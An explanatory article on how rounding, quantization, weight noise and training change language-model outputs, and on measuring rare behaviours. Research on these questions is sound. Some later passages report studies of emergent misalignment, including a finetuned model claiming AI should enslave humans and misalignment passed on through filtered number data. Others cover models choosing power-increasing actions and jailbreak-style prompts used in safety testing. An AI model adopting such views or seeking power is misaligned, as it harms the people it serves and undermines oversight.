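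Khan and Kumar R's study, published in November 2026, shows how quickly short outputs diverge. They used Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million weights, in bfloat16 on one GPU. Their reference run handled one prompt at a time and generated one token per pass through the model. They compared it with three common methods that would give exactly the same text without rounding:

- **Speculative decoding** guesses several tokens cheaply and checks them in a single pass.
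- **Padding** adds filler tokens to bring prompts to a standard length.
- **Batching** runs several prompts together.

On 150 prompts, with outputs of up to 128 tokens, checking four guesses at a time changed 60% of the outputs, padding changed 68%, and running prompts in batches of four changed 69%. All 296 first divergences occurred where the reference run's top two logits differed by 0.375 or less, though only 10.9% of positions had a gap that small. The top two logits were exactly tied at 39% of these divergences.

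These figures imply a rate per token. If every token has the same chance p of starting a divergence, an output of L tokens stays the same with probability (1 − p)^L. The outputs averaged 125 tokens, and speculative decoding left 40% of them unchanged, so

(1 − p)^125 = 0.40

p = 1 − 0.40^(1/125) ≈ 0.007

or about 0.7% per token. Padding and batching both give about 0.9%. At 0.7%, half of all outputs diverge within about 100 tokens. The chance that a 1,000-token output stays the same is 0.993^1000, or about 0.0009, which is less than one in a thousand.

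The rate of divergence per token is not really constant. If it were, about 37% of outputs would diverge within 64 tokens, but the measured share was 32%. The rate also depends on the prompt. Speculative decoding changed 41% of answers to arithmetic problems (about 0.4% per token) and 81% of answers to easy science questions (about 1.3% per token). At the arithmetic rate, about one in 70 outputs of 1,000 tokens would stay the same.

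Khan and Kumar R also counted changed tokens directly. They made each method follow the reference text, so that one change could not cause the next. On 42 arithmetic prompts, they found 7.0 to 8.8 changes per 1,000 positions, depending on the source of the error. The very close match to the derived rate is partly luck, since two other sets of prompts gave 17 and 19 per 1,000 for speculative decoding.

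Cooper and colleagues instead estimated the rate from margins, for three models with 3 to 8 billion weights. For small x, the share of positions with a margin below x is roughly ρx, where ρ is between 0.06 and 0.17 depending on the model. Switching to another type of GPU in bfloat16 typically shifts the margin by 0.063, and half of these shifts are toward the second token. The rate is therefore ½ × 0.063 × ρ, or about 0.2% to 0.5% per token. They used a fuller version of this calculation and the formula 1 − (1 − p)^L to predict the share of outputs that would diverge. The median prediction was 1.5 times the measured share.

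The share of exposed positions is proportional to x, so cutting the rounding error to a tenth cuts the number of changed tokens to about a tenth. Greater precision therefore makes divergence rarer, but only identical arithmetic rules it out.

The table compares these results with those of Du and colleagues, who kept the GPU the same and switched between the two 16-bit formats in six models.

| Study | What changed between runs | Outputs with different text, 16-bit arithmetic | Outputs with different text, 32-bit arithmetic |
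|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and Kumar R | Speculation, padding or batching | 60–69% | Not tested |
| Yuan and colleagues, one model on MATH500 | GPU type, number of GPUs, batch size | Over 90% | 2.2% |
| Cooper and colleagues | GPU type | 31–100% | 0–0.5% |
| Du and colleagues | Number format | 49–100% | 11–12%, one model |

The 11–12% in the last row remains because bfloat16 and float16 store slightly different versions of the weights, and computing with 32 bits afterwards does not remove the difference. All these tests used models with no more than about 12 billion weights. Larger models may have wider margins, but their sums are also longer, so their rate could be higher or lower.

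Cooper and colleagues also came across a cause unrelated to arithmetic. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so test runs on either side of midnight used different prompts. This alone caused up to 37.6% of outputs to diverge.

### Is this chaos?

Several researchers describe this sensitivity as chaos. A chaotic system follows fixed rules and stays within bounds, but small differences between its starting states grow exponentially on average. If two states start a distance d₀ apart, their distance after t steps is approximately

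d(t) ≈ d₀ × e^(λt)

where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. Differences grow if λ is positive and shrink if it is negative. With λ = 0.3, a difference grows by 35% per step and takes about 107 steps to get from 10^−16 to 0.01. The formula stops working once the states are far apart, because a bounded system cannot keep separating forever.

Greedy decoding fits this definition poorly. Two different texts differ by at least one token, so the difference between them cannot be arbitrarily small. A finite context window also holds only finitely many sequences, so in exact arithmetic a model that keeps generating must eventually repeat itself. This repetition guarantee matters little in practice, because the number of possible sequences has hundreds of thousands of digits.

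Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, looked inside a single pass through a model. They made tiny changes to the numbers that represent the prompt and measured the effect on the last list of numbers before the logits. They found three regimes:

- **Constant.** Rounding erases the smallest changes completely, and the result is identical to the last bit.
- **Chaotic.** Somewhat larger changes make the result jump unpredictably, because rounding errors dominate.
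- **Signal-dominated.** Larger changes still have a greater effect than the rounding errors do.

The researchers measured instability by dividing the change in the result by the change in the input. For Llama 3.1 8B, the median was zero and the mean was in the millions, because a few jumps were divided by extremely small steps. The jumps themselves were small, and the average logit margin stayed above 0.5. To show that such jumps can change a token, the researchers constructed a near-tie and tested a grid of points only 10^−10 apart. About 16% of neighboring points gave different tokens. This is good evidence that near-ties are fragile, but it does not give a Lyapunov exponent for generated text, because the researchers tracked an error through one pass rather than over many tokens.

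In *Chaos in reason* (July 2026), Jaca, Török and Benedek followed generated text. They made small random changes to the numbers representing a prompt and let a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model continue greedily. At each token, they compared the runs' hidden states (the activations for the latest token). In about 90% of pairs of runs, the first tokens were identical. While the tokens matched, the distance between hidden states could even shrink, which gives a negative exponent. The distance jumped when one run picked a different token.

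Jaca and colleagues consider this pattern of a quiet period followed by a single jump consistent with chaos in a system with discrete states, but they acknowledge that it prevents a reliable estimate of the overall exponent. The formula describes steady exponential growth, which this pattern does not show.

The way logits become tokens explains the pattern. Suppose that only two tokens are plausible and the margin between them is g. At temperature t, the softmax gives the leading token a probability of

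p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/t))

A small error in g changes p by p(1 − p)/t times the error. At t = 0.1, this factor is 2.5 at an exact tie and about 10^−12 at a margin of 3. As t approaches zero, the factor grows without limit at a tie and shrinks to zero everywhere else. Greedy decoding is this limit, where an error usually leaves the token unchanged but occasionally replaces it with another.

A rounding error that leaves the current token unchanged can still affect later ones. To save time, the model caches the keys and values that attention computes for each token, including any rounding errors in them. When Jaca and colleagues limited how far back attention could reach, the runs never diverged at some intermediate limits. By the time the altered prompt was out of reach, all the text within reach was identical. Khan and Kumar R separated errors in the cache from errors in the current pass. Cache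 errors changed the top token at 42 of 5,253 positions, and errors in the current pass changed it at 40.

In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (October 2026), Jones removed the choice of token. The model receives an average of the lists of numbers that represent all the tokens, weighted by each token's probability, instead of the list for one chosen token. The prompt stays fixed, and each new average replaces the last one. The state can therefore change by arbitrarily small amounts, which makes a Lyapunov exponent meaningful. The loop settles into a repeating cycle or behaves chaotically, depending on the temperature and on a fixed adjustment to the activations.

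Jones ran 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops of a small Qwen-2.5 model twice in 64-bit arithmetic, changing only how the computer grouped them into batches. For 190 of the chaotic loops, the two runs moved more than 1% apart, at roughly the step their exponents predicted, and for 173 they came to favor different tokens. For 182 of the periodic loops, the two runs stayed within 1% of each other for all 1,500 steps, and for only seven did they come to favor different tokens. When Jones held the shapes of the calculations fixed, the two runs of every loop were identical to the last bit. In bfloat16, nearly all pairs of runs separated within a step or two, whether the loop was chaotic or periodic.

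The 64-bit results are strong evidence of chaos, but they come from a system that does not generate ordinary text. Jones also tested whether prompts that made the loop chaotic led to worse ordinary answers on 4,000 multiplication problems. Answers to those prompts scored 7.1 points lower, but the gap vanished after adjusting for problem difficulty. For ordinary greedy decoding, the rate of changed tokens is more informative than an exponent, because the text shows no growing difference before the first token changes.

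### Repeatable text and its cost

Repeating exactly the same calculation on the same machine gives the same text. A commercial provider cannot easily do this, because the size of each batch depends on how many other people are using the service, and a repeated request may go to a different machine.

Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order no matter how many requests share the batch. Cooper and colleagues cite a slowdown of about 20% in matrix multiplication for the kernels that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published in 2025. Khan and Kumar R cite another group's figure of up to 56% more time overall. Even with batch-invariant kernels, the same prompt and weights can still give different text on different types of GPU.

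Full 32-bit arithmetic doubles memory use and running time, according to Yuan and colleagues. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. LayerCast used 34% less memory than full 32-bit arithmetic and kept the share of diverging outputs below 3.4%.

Cooper and colleagues went further with ReproFuse, which combines 32-bit arithmetic with a fixed order of addition. It ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. Across three types of GPU and twelve combinations of model and test, only one problem gave different text. The difference came from the attention calculation, where they had not fixed the order of addition.

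Du and colleagues used 32-bit arithmetic only where it was most needed, recomputing the logits when the margin was below 0.001. For TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights, this raised the share of identical outputs on school mathematics problems from 41% to 63% and added less than 4% to the running time. Recomputing the logits at every step took about 2.5 times as long and did slightly worse, at 60%, because it also disturbed steps where the two formats had agreed. The benefit disappeared in batches of eight.

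Khan and Kumar R found a different problem when they rechecked low-margin tokens in speculative decoding, one token at a time. The recheck used a cache that already contained the other method's rounding errors, so 58 of 100 outputs still differed from the reference, compared with 61 without the check. Rebuilding the cache before each recheck removed every difference, but it took 7.2 passes through the model per token, while ordinary decoding takes one. The most efficient version that worked still took 3.6.

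Fixed-shape decoding took far less computation. Every pass handles five token positions, with filler in any that aren't needed, so guessing tokens no longer changes the shape of the calculation. Outputs with and without guessing matched on all 100 prompts, and guessing reduced the number of passes to 0.75 per token. But each pass does more arithmetic than a one-token pass, so the saving in computation is smaller than the drop in passes suggests.

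The fixed-shape outputs still differed from the one-token reference on 66 of the 100 prompts. Neither text is the "correct" one, and fixing the shape makes a model's text repeatable but no more accurate. When Khan and Kumar R compared their methods with a 32-bit copy of the model, the one-token reference disagreed with the copy at 34 of 5,380 positions, and speculative decoding disagreed with it at 24.

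Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead trained the model to leave wider margins between its top two tokens. The share of outputs that changed with batching fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy on the school mathematics problems also fell, by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

### Different text or a different answer?

An auditor reproducing a logged response needs the same tokens, but most users need only the same answer. Khan and Kumar R checked whether answers to multiple-choice science questions changed when the text did. In 192 cases, the text changed and both versions named an option. The option changed in two of these cases, and only the explanation changed in the rest.

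Du and colleagues found a larger gap between formats. On school math problems, 41% of TinyLlama's outputs had identical text in bfloat16 and float16, and 58% had the same final number. Only 26% of the programs written by the 3-billion-weight Qwen-2.5 had identical text in both formats, but on 98% of problems the two programs either both passed their tests or both failed.

Average accuracy can stay nearly the same while individual answers change. On 100 school mathematics problems, the same Qwen model scored 27% in bfloat16 and 28% in float16, but it got nine problems right only in bfloat16 and ten right only in float16. Llama 3.2 3B, which got 66% right, had only two such changes per 100 problems. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but answers that a model gets right only by a narrow margin are probably the easiest to change.

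Jones's results for ordinary text are consistent with this. Qwen-2.5 7B solved 89% of a set of school mathematics problems with greedy decoding, and changing the batch size from 16 to 8 altered 2.3% of its answers. For three reasoning models that sampled their text, between 10% and 22% of answers changed. All 132 of those changes were on problems where at least one run hit a limit on reasoning or answer length. When both runs finished within the limits, none of the 477 answers changed.

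Reaching the token limit may also explain some, but perhaps not all, of the 9-point variation that Yuan and colleagues found on AIME, where the problems are hard and the limit was 32,768 tokens. When Jones raised the reasoning limit from 1,536 to 4,096 tokens for one of the three models, the batch layout still changed 17% of its sampled answers.

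## What small changes to the weights do

Rounding during a calculation can change the text a model produces even though the stored weights stay the same. Developers also change the weights, by storing them in fewer bits or by training the model further. Many of these changes have almost no visible effect, but some ruin the model or alter its behavior on subjects the training did not cover.

### Direction matters more than size

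The gradient of a logit is a list of N numbers, one for each weight, that give the rate at which the logit rises as that weight rises. If gᵢ is the gradient for weight i and Δwᵢ is a small change in that weight, the logit z changes by approximately

Δz ≈ g₁Δw₁ + g₂Δw₂ + … + g_NΔw_N

A weight with a gradient of zero makes no difference, and changes to different weights can cancel out.

In the toy model, the logits after *sun* are 0.47 for *sun* and 0.34 for *rain*, a margin of 0.13. Adding 1 to all nine weights moves the configuration a distance of 3 (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) but doesn't change any probability. Raising only the logit for *rain* after *sun* by 0.14 moves the configuration less than a twentieth as far, but it makes *rain* the top choice after *sun*. Under greedy decoding, the prompt *snow* then gives *sun rain* instead of *sun sun*, although the probability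 of *rain* after *sun* has risen only from 0.35 to 0.38. The same increase for *rain* after *snow* would not change any greedy output, because the margin there is 0.69.

A small step along the gradient changes a logit more than any other step of the same length. A random step of that length typically has an effect √N times smaller, where N is the number of weights, because the effects of the individual weight changes mostly cancel. For a model with 7 billion weights, √N is about 84,000.

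The formula is exact for the toy model, whose weights are its logits. In a transformer it is approximate and works only for small changes, because weights in different layers multiply one another. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, tested it on a 7-billion-weight OLMo-3 model. They added random noise to every weight and recorded where the model's top token changed on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.00025, the formula reproduced 97.5% of the changes. This fell to 89.7% at 0.001 and 25.3% at 0.006.

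### Storing the weights in fewer bits

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a smaller set of values so the model takes up less memory. Developers often check the result by comparing average test scores, which can stay about the same even when many answers change.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) proposed counting "flips", answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Suppose that F answers flip on a test of Q questions, and that a fraction f of the flips are improvements. The score then changes by

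F(2f − 1) / Q

which is the breakdown that *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) uses. If exactly half the flips are improvements, the score does not change, however many there are.

*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested reward models, which score answers, on picking the better of two answers. In one test, storing a 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model in a 4-bit format changed 119 of 2,985 decisions. Accuracy fell by only 0.03 points because 59 of the changes were for the better and 60 for the worse. The changes were concentrated in difficult comparisons, and in one adversarial group 12–13% of decisions changed.

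*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports 1,707 comparisons of original and compressed models. The median share of flipped answers was 12%, while the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points. Recent compressed versions released by vendors flipped a median of 4.8% of answers, compared with 13.7% for older community versions. Better compression may explain part of this improvement, but the recent versions also came from different and often larger models.

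Some of these flips would have happened without any change to the weights. *Exact on Paper* (2026) measured how many answers flipped when the same requests arrived in a different order, which can change the batches and therefore the rounding.

| Test | Answers flipped by reordering requests | Answers flipped with 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 5.9–6.3% | 7.1% |
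| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.3–1.6% | 2.5% |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.3–0.4% | 2.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.4–1.4% | 2.6% |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.8–1.4% | 4.5% |

On MATH500, storing the weights in 8 bits flipped barely more answers than reordering did, but on MMLU it flipped at least six times as many. A flip count is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison run on unchanged weights. Batch-invariant kernels solve this problem. With them, reordering flipped none of the 3,380 answers.

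Average scores stay about the same until the predictions have changed noticeably. In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026), models with added noise kept their original accuracy as long as the KL divergence from the original predictions stayed below 0.01. Above that, accuracy fell roughly linearly with the divergence. Individual answers are more sensitive. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) found that the share of changed decisions was about equal to the total variation distance, the amount of probability that moves from some options to others.

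With too few bits, models collapse. Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, tested three models at six levels of precision from 8 bits to 2. The models had to complete 67 tasks by calling tools, such as a weather lookup, mostly in response to requests in Polish. All three collapsed between 3 bits and 2:

- **Bielik 11B** fell from 71.6% of tasks completed to 4.5%. It mostly invented an answer at the first step.
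- **Bielik-Minitron 7B** fell from 46.3% to 14.9%. Its failed attempts were long, with a median of 9,100 tokens over four steps.
- **Llama-PLLuM 8B** fell from 22.4% to 1.5%. At every precision, most of its steps had a valid format but it failed on the content.

The 7B model was derived from the 11B one by compression, yet the two failed differently. The position of the cliff also depended on the scoring. An earlier version of the test, which marked correct calculations as wrong if the model had rounded an intermediate result, placed the cliff between 4 and 3 bits.

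### Equivalent weights that round differently

Rounding changes some functionally equivalent configurations less than others. Suppose a 4-bit format has seven steps on each side of zero, and the largest value in each group sets the step size. For a group containing 7 and 0.4, the step is 1, so 7 is exact but 0.4 becomes 0. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives 5.23 and 4.67, which need a step of only 0.75. Rounding these and rotating back gives 6.87 and 0.53. The overall error drops from 0.40 to 0.18 because the rotated values are closer in size.

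Bento and Seabra's learned rotations work this way. In their Llama 2 7B experiment, the ordinary and rotated versions both had a perplexity of 4.08 at 16 bits. With 4-bit weights, perplexity rose to 13.22 for the ordinary version but only to 5.45 for the rotated one.

Lower perplexity did not always bring higher scores on reasoning tests. With the activations also rounded to 4 bits, the rotated Llama model still had lower perplexity than the ordinary one (6.73 against 9.25), but it averaged less on five reasoning tests (59.4% against 60.9%). In the much smaller Qwen-2.5 0.5B, rotation raised the average by 2.3 points.

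### Single weights that ruin a model

Rounding changes almost every weight a little. Yu, Wang and colleagues instead set individual weights to zero (*The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, 2024). In Llama-7B, setting one particular weight to zero destroyed the model's ability to write.

| Version of Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1% | 5.67 |
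| One "super weight" set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.08 |

Some of those 7,000 weights were larger than the super weight, so removing them moved the configuration much further but did far less damage.

The super weight is one of the "down" weights in an early layer. It multiplies an activation that is already large and produces an enormous one. Skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output, then carry this activation through the rest of the network. Without the super weight, the activation shrinks by 75%, and probability shifts to common words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model predicts "cold" with 81.4% probability, but without the super weight its top prediction is "the", at 9.0%. Restoring the activation by hand recovers just over 40% of the lost accuracy, so the super weight must also act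 in other ways.

Yu and colleagues located super weights by looking for these spikes in activation, which takes a single pass through the model. Most of the models they examined had no more than three super weights, and none had more than six. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports a similar pattern for whole blocks of weights, called experts. In models that choose among many experts, a very small number of them are pivotal.

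*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) confirmed the collapse in five models using the published positions. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. Accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, so such a test can miss much of the damage to a model's writing.

They also removed the largest weights in five other models and found no measurable effect. They conclude in their abstract that the collapse does not occur in all language models. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because Yu and colleagues had already shown that super weights need not be the largest weights. The five models may have critical weights among the smaller ones.

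Subramanian and colleagues also tried training only the weights they had ranked as most important by size. In OLMo-1B, training between 100 and 8,192 of these weights lowered accuracy on the science test from 61% to about 25%, the level of guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices raised accuracy to 64%. Weights that are essential to a model may therefore be poor choices for training to improve it.

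### Random noise and nearby specialists

Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each weight of a 7-billion-weight model moves the configuration a distance of about 84. Setting one weight to zero moves it only by the size of that weight, which is normally far smaller. Yet models usually keep working after the noise, and some even improve, so most directions around a trained model must matter little, though a few matter greatly.

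*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) measured how often such noise improves performance on a particular task. In Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, the share of noisy copies that improved grew with model size. The noise that helped most with one task tended to hurt performance on others.

They turned this into a training method that creates up to 5,000 copies of a model with random changes to the weights, tests each on a small set of examples, keeps the best 50 and takes a majority vote among their answers. The vote matched or beat standard training methods in most tests. On school math problems with a 3-billion-weight model, however, 19.0 points of the gain came from putting answers in the required format and 12.3 from solving problems the model had previously got wrong.

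Gan and Isola interpret their results as evidence that large models lie in a "thicket" of task specialists. To see what produces a thicket, they trained a small network to continue several types of curve, such as sine waves and straight lines. Adding noise to its weights then produced varied continuations, some of which fit a straight line well. A network trained only on straight lines already predicted them almost perfectly, and noise added little variety. Noise had a negligible effect on an untrained network's predictions.

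Dufour and colleagues reproduced the gains in language models but dispute the explanation. They left the weights unchanged and gave each copy its own random adjustment to the logits, which stayed the same for every token and prompt. On the MATH-500 test, a vote among these copies raised OLMo-3's accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%. Adding noise to the weights instead gave 74.7% with the same number of copies. A majority vote among ordinary sampled answers reached 77.7%, so most of the gain did not depend on finding better weights. In weaker models, selecting the best copies mattered more, because a plain vote included too many bad answers.

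These experiments do not rule out real specialists near the trained weights. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) gives more direct evidence because it tested noisy copies individually. For each of 18 models, it tried 300 random changes, selected the 20 copies that did best on one set of school math problems, and tested them on another set. For 12 of the models, some of the selected copies still beat the original, but on average only a fifth did. Most of the apparent specialists had probably been lucky on the first set.

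### Narrow training with broad effects

Training chooses its direction. If it moves the weights by a small step η along the gradient g_A of one logit, another logit B changes by approximately

Δz_B ≈ η (g_A · g_B)

where g_B is the gradient of logit B and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. In the toy model, logits for different prompts use separate weights, so this product is zero. In a transformer, all prompts share most of the weights, and training on one subject can affect answers about another.

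Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no comment about the security flaws. The trained model also gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans. They call this emergent misalignment. On a selected set of questions, 20% of the trained model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. With GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

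The insecure code alone did not explain the misalignment. The same code did not produce similar misalignment when the user in the training examples asked for the flaws, for instance for teaching, and neither did secure code. However, the misalignment rates depend on the questions, and GPT-4o itself judged the answers. Misaligned answers were more common when the model was asked to answer in a code-like format.

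Betley and colleagues describe how Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter, which adds the product of one column and one row of numbers to a weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, 8,192 numbers determine the changes to all 16.8 million weights. The change therefore needs few adjustable numbers, but the new weights may still be far from the original ones.

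One explanation is that models already contain features linked to many kinds of harmful behavior, and training on insecure code strengthens them. M. Wang and colleagues (2025) found a "toxic persona" feature that became stronger during such training and was then active on unrelated prompts. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that training shifted activations in similar directions for training prompts and unrelated test prompts. Activations from before the training also partly predicted how well aligned the answers would be afterwards.

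Evidence from the weights themselves is less consistent. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that the weight change from training on insecure code lined up with a previously identified misalignment direction 3.7 times as strongly as expected by chance. It lined up with a second direction, which the researchers constructed independently, at most 1.5 times as strongly as expected by chance.

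Training data can make a model misaligned even if it doesn't look harmful. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers took a version of GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence containing a number with known negative associations, such as 666, but training another model on the rest could still make it misaligned.

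### How training runs separate

Training consists of many small steps, so a slight difference between two runs can grow. Suppose two copies of a model differ by δ in one direction, and each step moves the weights down the slope of the error by η times that slope. If the curvature h, the rate at which the slope changes, is constant in that direction, then after one step the difference is

(1 − ηh) δ

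With η = 0.1 and h = 1, the difference shrinks by 10% per step. With h = −1, as at the top of a ridge, it grows by 10% per step, so a difference of one millionth reaches 1 in about 145 steps. Real curvature changes during training, but Kwok and colleagues (2025) did find that training runs are highly sensitive to their initial conditions.

Training runs that start from different random weights can end with weights that are far apart, even if the models learn similar functions. One way to compare two such models is to move in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and measure the error along the way. The loss barrier is the highest error on the path minus the average error at its two ends.

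A barrier can appear even between models that compute the same function. The two-neuron network described earlier (a = 2, b = −1, c = 3, d = 5) gives 5 when x = −1, and swapping its neurons does not change this output. But halfway between the two configurations, a and b are both 0.5, c and d are both 4, and the output is 0. Putting the neurons back in the same order before averaging removes the barrier.

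Li and Shen (2026) did this with pairs of separately trained language models in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*. They compared their method with a standard one, which reorders and rotates one model to match its weights as closely as possible to the other's. Theirs starts from that alignment and then adjusts the rotations and scales of both models to reduce the error along the path. None of these adjustments changes what either original model computes.

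| Pythia model | Barrier without alignment | After matching the weights | After Li and Shen's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million weights | 9.89 | 8.17 | 0.86 |
| 160 million weights | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| 410 million weights | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.37 |
| 1 billion weights | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |

For the largest model in the table, a barrier of 4.60 nats means perplexity at the worst point is about 100 times its typical value at the ends, while a barrier of 0.23 means it is 26% higher. Li and Shen call the barrier for the 160-million-weight model "near-zero", although it corresponds to a 20% increase in perplexity. The barrier also stayed low for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights but was significantly higher for OLMo-7B, so size alone does not determine whether a low path exists.

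Matching the weights barely lowered the barrier in the two smaller models and raised it in the two larger ones. Distance in weights is therefore a poor guide to distance in behavior, even after researchers account for many of the known symmetries. A low barrier is also a limited guide because it measures average error, so two models on the same low-error path can still answer individual questions differently.

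## Measuring behaviour without listing every output

Llama 3.1 has about 1.2 × 10^51 possible ten-token answers to any prompt. One pass through the model scores all 128,256 candidates for the next token, so calculating the probability of every answer would require about 9 × 10^45 passes. At a trillion passes a second, they would take about 3 × 10^26 years.

Most questions about a model's behavior don't require listing every output. To find out how often a model reveals a private address or writes insecure code, a tester needs only the total probability of the outputs that count as failures. The tester can calculate this total exactly for some short answers. In other cases, the tester can put bounds on it by examining a small part of the output tree, or estimate it from a random sample.

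### Answers that take one pass

If the answer is a single token, as in a multiple-choice question, one pass through the model gives its probability, apart from rounding. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose between two actions, one of which would, for example, increase its own power. They measured the probability of that choice under many different system prompts, which are the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's message.

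Calculating the probability of a longer text also takes only one pass if the tester already knows every token in it. The model can process all the positions at once, and multiplying the tokens' probabilities gives the probability of the text. Jones and colleagues did this for one fixed sentence of instructions for each of 19 dangerous substances. The result leaves out every other wording, including the same words in a different order, so the chance of a harmful answer can be much higher.

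### Searching the most likely branches first

Suppose we want the probability that the toy model's two-word forecast after *snow* mentions rain. We explore the tree by always expanding the most probable undecided branch. The total probability of the branches known to mention rain is a lower bound on the true value. Adding the probability of the undecided branches gives an upper bound, because at most all of their outputs mention rain.

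| Passes | Branch expanded | Mentions rain | Does not | Undecided | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | The prompt | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 to 1 |
| 2 | *sun* | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.51 to 0.61 |
| 3 | *snow* | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.54 |

The first pass settles every output that begins with *rain*, whatever its second word. Expanding *snow* before *sun* would have left much wider bounds after two passes, from 0.33 to 0.93.

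*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) applies this search to full-sized models and uses a separate program to check whether each finished answer has the property in question. It proves that no other order expands fewer texts when the goal is to settle every text whose probability is above some tolerance ε. Adding a token never raises a text's probability, so every beginning of such a text is also above ε. Any method has to expand all the unfinished texts above ε, and best-first search expands only those.

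The number of passes also has an upper limit that does not depend on vocabulary size. Fewer than 1/ε texts of any given length can have a probability above ε, since their probabilities cannot total more than 1. For answers of up to 32 tokens and a tolerance of ε = 0.001, the search needs fewer than 32 × 1,000 = 32,000 passes.

But the tolerance limits each undecided branch separately, so the undecided branches together can still hold most of the probability. With a branching factor of 1.28, the probability of a typical text falls below 0.001 after about 28 tokens. The search therefore suits short answers, and Wadhwa and colleagues capped their answers at 16 or 32 tokens.

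They tested BEAVER on five open models with 4 to 70 billion weights, using requests combined with instructions meant to get around the models' safety training. A prompt counted as risky if the search proved that failing answers had a total probability above 10%. Of 300 prompts that invited toxic language, BEAVER proved 279 risky for Llama 3.3 70B, while a sampling method with the same limit of 2,500 passes per prompt proved only 34.

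The comparison favours tree search, because the sampling method also had to reach certainty. It added up the exact probabilities of the different answers it drew, so repeated answers added nothing to the total. Ordinary sampling accepts a small chance of error and needs far less computation. On average, toxic answers accounted for at least 76% of Llama's probability, and 2,500 passes are enough to generate about 78 full-length answers. For a typical prompt, a sample of that size would almost certainly show a failure rate above 10%.

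Tree search can also be combined with sampling. A reasoning model's long working is too varied to search, but the short answer that follows may be searchable. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the working of two reasoning models and searched only the answers. When the code drafted in the working passed the security check, the final answer was still risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other, so checking the working alone would have missed those failures.

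Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, choose branches differently, by following a direction in the model's activations that is linked to harmful answers. Even if the direction is a poor guide, the exact probabilities of the harmful answers found can't add up to more than the model's total probability of giving a harmful answer. Because this sum is only a lower bound, the method can prove that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe.

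### Sampling and the rule of three

Sampling works for answers of any length. If a fraction p of a model's outputs have some property, then the share in a sample of n independent outputs has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

This formula doesn't include the vocabulary size or the output length. With 1,000 samples, the estimate of the toy model's 54% chance of mentioning rain has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. It would be the same for a 54% chance in a model with 10^2,554 possible outputs, just as an opinion poll needs no more respondents in a large country than in a small one.

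Rare failures are harder to measure. When the failure rate p is small, the standard deviation of an estimate from n samples is about 1/√(pn) of the rate, so measuring a one-in-a-million rate to within about 10% takes 100 million samples.

Many tests find no failures at all. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

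(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces such bounds to Clopper and Pearson (1934) and Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983).

A million trials without a failure therefore give an upper bound of three failures per million. The true rate may be zero, but a model failing at the upper bound would fail about 3,000 times in a billion uses. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that lowering the bound to one in a billion would require three billion trials without a failure.

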